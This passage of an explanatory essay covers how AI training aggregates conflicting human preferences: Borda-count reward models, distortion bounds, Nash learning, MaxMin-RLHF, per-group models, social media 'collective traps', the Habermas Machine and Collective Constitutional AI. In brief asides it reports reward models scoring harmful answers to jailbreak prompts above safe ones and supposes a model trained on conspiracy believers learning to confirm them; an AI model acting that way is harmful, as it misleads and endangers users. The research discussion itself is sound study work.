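| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the tactful answer first, although 60% of users prefer the blunt one. This ranking may be better for users' welfare, since the other 40% seem to dislike bluntness a good deal. But the tactful answer ranks first only because the developer happened to include a refusal as a third option, which the 40% rank between the tactful and blunt answers. If the data had covered only the tactful and blunt answers, the blunt one would have ranked first.

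Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer a refusal to tactful advice, the tactful answer's count would fall to 40%, and their favourite would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to say less about the grant. This saves the majority a little reading and may leave poorer students unaware that they could afford college.

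The Borda count ranks options by average welfare if people's departures from the average are like random noise that follows the same pattern for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

Developers can detect disagreement among raters by training a model to predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and it was nearly as good at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions (66% against 68%). This caution suits dangerous requests, but for jokes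 or recipes it would favour responses that nobody dislikes much.

### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any system could achieve to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the average welfare that was possible.

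They assume that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people choose according to the Boltzmann model. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited data. They also prove that standard training can't do worse than the square of this number, provided it is free to move the system as far as it likes from its starting point.

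| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof relies on a population whose votes cancel out. In one example, β = 5 and 11.2% of users get 1 unit from option A and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from A and 0.05 from each of the others. The small group almost always picks A, while the large group picks the other option only 56% of the time, so every comparison splits 50-50. A is worth 0.112 on average and the others about 0.044 each, but no one can tell from the votes which option is A.

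Gölz and colleagues show that standard training can do far worse under the usual limit on how much it can change a system. The distortion then grows exponentially with β. This happens because the scores fit the pairs that people compared most often, while the limit may force the system to choose between two responses that people rarely compared.

An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons on average, rather than giving each response a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit. It would still open the market at 5 a.m., because 60% of residents prefer that and none of them vote by mistake.

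Aouad and colleagues change the training in another way, so that the model learns only which option most people prefer, not by how much. If people's differences from the average are symmetric, the option most people prefer also has the higher average welfare. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, this method's results differed from the population's true average preference in 8% of comparisons, against 12% for standard training. The differences in the town are not symmetric, since a large group gains a little and a smaller group loses a lot, so this method also picks 5 a.m.

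### Comparing how much people gain and lose

To find that the early market does more harm than good, someone has to compare one resident's lost sleep with another's convenience. Many economists have doubted that this is possible. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 claim that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

Arrow himself found a drawback to refusing to compare people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains his proof that a rule that uses only people's rankings of three or more options cannot meet three modest demands at once: to follow any preference that everyone shares, to rank two options without regard to the others, and not to let one person decide everything. The Borda count fails the second demand, as the blunt and tactful answers showed.

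In 1955 Harsanyi argued that society should add up people's utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is as well. From this it follows that

society's utility = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + … + a constant

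where each U is one person's utility and each w is a weight.

These utilities do show how strongly a person cares about one thing compared with another in her own life. If a woman thinks a 1-in-10 chance of losing her job is as bad as certainly losing her Saturday lie-in, losing the job counts ten times as much for her as losing the lie-in.

Different people's utilities have no common unit, however. If we divide all of a person's utilities by 10, they still describe the same preferences. If we do this for everyone who lives near the square, the average change from opening early becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1, or +0.2, and the early market looks like an improvement. The theorem allows both calculations and does not show which is right. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also says that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the utility scale itself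 means something.

Some economists try to derive the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds conditions that lead to equal weights, while *Quantifying Inefficiency* calculates unique weights from people's preferences alone. These methods can set a scale for comparing people, but a developer must still assume that the scale matches how much people really gain and lose.

Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They doubted that Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being at all, because they come from choices between gambles. A man who takes a sure €400 over an even chance of €1,000 may dislike gambling but get just as much from each extra euro as anyone else. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise quantity attached to it that Harsanyi could have failed to measure. Weymark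 (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of the theory but still does not think the defence succeeds.

The theorem also doesn't apply when people disagree about the facts. It assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. For example, a brother and sister might each believe they have an 80% chance of winning a lawsuit over their mother's house, where the winner gains 5 units and the loser loses 10. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so both want to sue, although together they will lose 5 whoever wins. Their unanimous preference is poor evidence of what is good for them because their beliefs can't both be true. An assistant would help them more by going through the evidence for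 each side's case.

Developers who refuse to compare people's gains and losses still do so implicitly when they combine preferences. Counting votes equally treats each loser's loss as no bigger than each winner's gain. Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the best and worst options are equally far apart for everyone, and asking what people would pay gives more weight to the rich. The information in people's mistakes helps with the comparison only if everyone is about equally careful.

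Common knowledge is enough to settle the market case, since almost anyone would agree that losing sleep every week is worse than buying vegetables three hours later. It helps much less when a joke about religion amuses one user and offends another.

### Separate models for different people

An assistant can avoid many of these comparisons by responding differently to different people. Brodkey and colleagues developed a way to do this for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Their system learns a mixture of responses for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixtures for all the groups she belongs to. When she compares two responses, the system adjusts the mixtures for those groups.

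They prove that, with enough data, this method gives every group at once the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the system can choose it, that group loses almost nothing.

They tested the method on ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, and on ratings that a language model, playing people of different ages and backgrounds, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The learning system received one simulated comparison per person and none of the ratings. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as it would under the best single mixture for its members.

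| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixtures for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, training one system for everyone left the worst-served group worse off than serving coffees at random would have. But disagreements about coffee are the easiest kind to handle, because nobody has to drink what someone else likes. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and they treated a given rating as worth the same to everyone.

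A developer can learn how people differ only if the responses people compare also differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. A user choosing between two responses that express much the same values has no way to show that they hold quite different ones.

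Training separate models for people who disagree about facts is a bad solution. A model trained on ratings from people who believe in conspiracy theories would probably learn to confirm them. An AI system could let people choose the tone and length of its answers, but it should keep the same standards of accuracy for everyone.

### Protecting the group that does worst

When everyone has to share an outcome, a developer could choose whatever is best for the group that does worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and then train the AI to raise the lowest of the groups' scores. They report that this improved results for minority groups by over 33% without worsening results for the majority.

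Under this rule, the market would open at 8 a.m., since nobody loses 10 units with the later opening. It would still open at 8 if the earlier opening gave 60% of residents 10 units each and took only 1 from each of the others, even though the average resident would gain 5.6 units from opening early. A tiny group could therefore block almost anything. Applying the rule also requires comparing groups to determine which one is doing worst.

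Brodkey and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each group's utility with the best that group could have had. Dividing all of a group's utilities by 10 doesn't change this ratio, called the group's distortion, because both numbers shrink by the same factor. A developer can therefore check whether a system neglects some group without deciding whose gains are larger. The ratio still depends on what counts as zero welfare and on comparisons within the group.

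### Choices that depend on what everyone else does

Sometimes everyone chooses well given what the others are doing, yet most would be better off if nobody had the option. Suppose a student's social life is worth 4 to her if she and all her friends use an app, 1 if she alone stays off it, and 6 if nobody uses it. She and her friends will all use the app. An AI that watched them would correctly infer that using it is better for each of them than being the only one to leave, but it would be wrong to infer that the app is good for them.

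Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether social media works like this, using more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, for different people to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that their answers could affect real offers. The authors give these results in a 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*:

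| Answers from users of each platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if the researchers also asked others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participants at their university to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |
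| Share who said they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay even more to have everyone leave. Users who wished the platform gone but stayed on it most often gave fear of missing out as their reason. When asked about a maps app, which has no social side, only 5% of students wanted a world without it.

The payments that students wanted in exchange for leaving the platforms on their own would normally count as evidence that the platforms benefit them. The students were sincere and may have been well informed, but the payments measured only how much they wanted to avoid leaving while others stayed. The same caution applies to the roughly $100 that Facebook users wanted in the study by Allcott and colleagues, because their friends would have stayed on Facebook.

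The case is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Fewer than half of users put a negative value on Instagram, and the average was only $6. The two ways of asking also give different answers about which platform users would rather be without. College students at one university see much more of one another than most users do, so older people may feel less trapped.

AI assistants could produce similar traps. If one job applicant uses an assistant to write a more impressive letter, she gains an advantage. Once every applicant does so, none of them has gained an advantage, and the employer has more to read. Yet each applicant would give the assistant a thumbs-up. A developer would have to ask people about options that no individual can choose, such as a limit on everyone's letters, to discover the problem.

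### Writing rules that people can accept

When people vote between two opening times for a market, the result can't show that moving the market to a car park outside town would suit almost everyone. People often find such options by talking to each other, and researchers have tried using language models to help larger groups do the same.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups in five steps:

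1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a few drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. They criticise the winning draft, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

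In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points during the discussion. The better statements followed the majority's position but included the minority's concerns.

The voting rule uses only rankings, so like the other methods, it doesn't capture how strongly people prefer one option to another. The written criticisms partly make up for this, since a resident can explain that the early market would wake her every week. Still, the study measured whether people agreed with the statements and did not follow anyone living under a policy the group had endorsed. A group can agree on a statement because it is vague or because its members share a false belief.

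Developers can also ask the public to write rules for the AI itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned statements with broad support, including across groups that usually voted differently, into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

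About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. However, the researchers had to decide which proposals to merge or leave out, so a different team might have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

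In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not.

A thousand people can spend an afternoon considering a rule that most users will never read, so they may notice effects on strangers that no user would mention in a rating. But they are judging in advance and, like the emergency staff who imagined life with a spinal injury, may be wrong about situations they have never faced. Neither project has tested whether the people who use the resulting models are better off.
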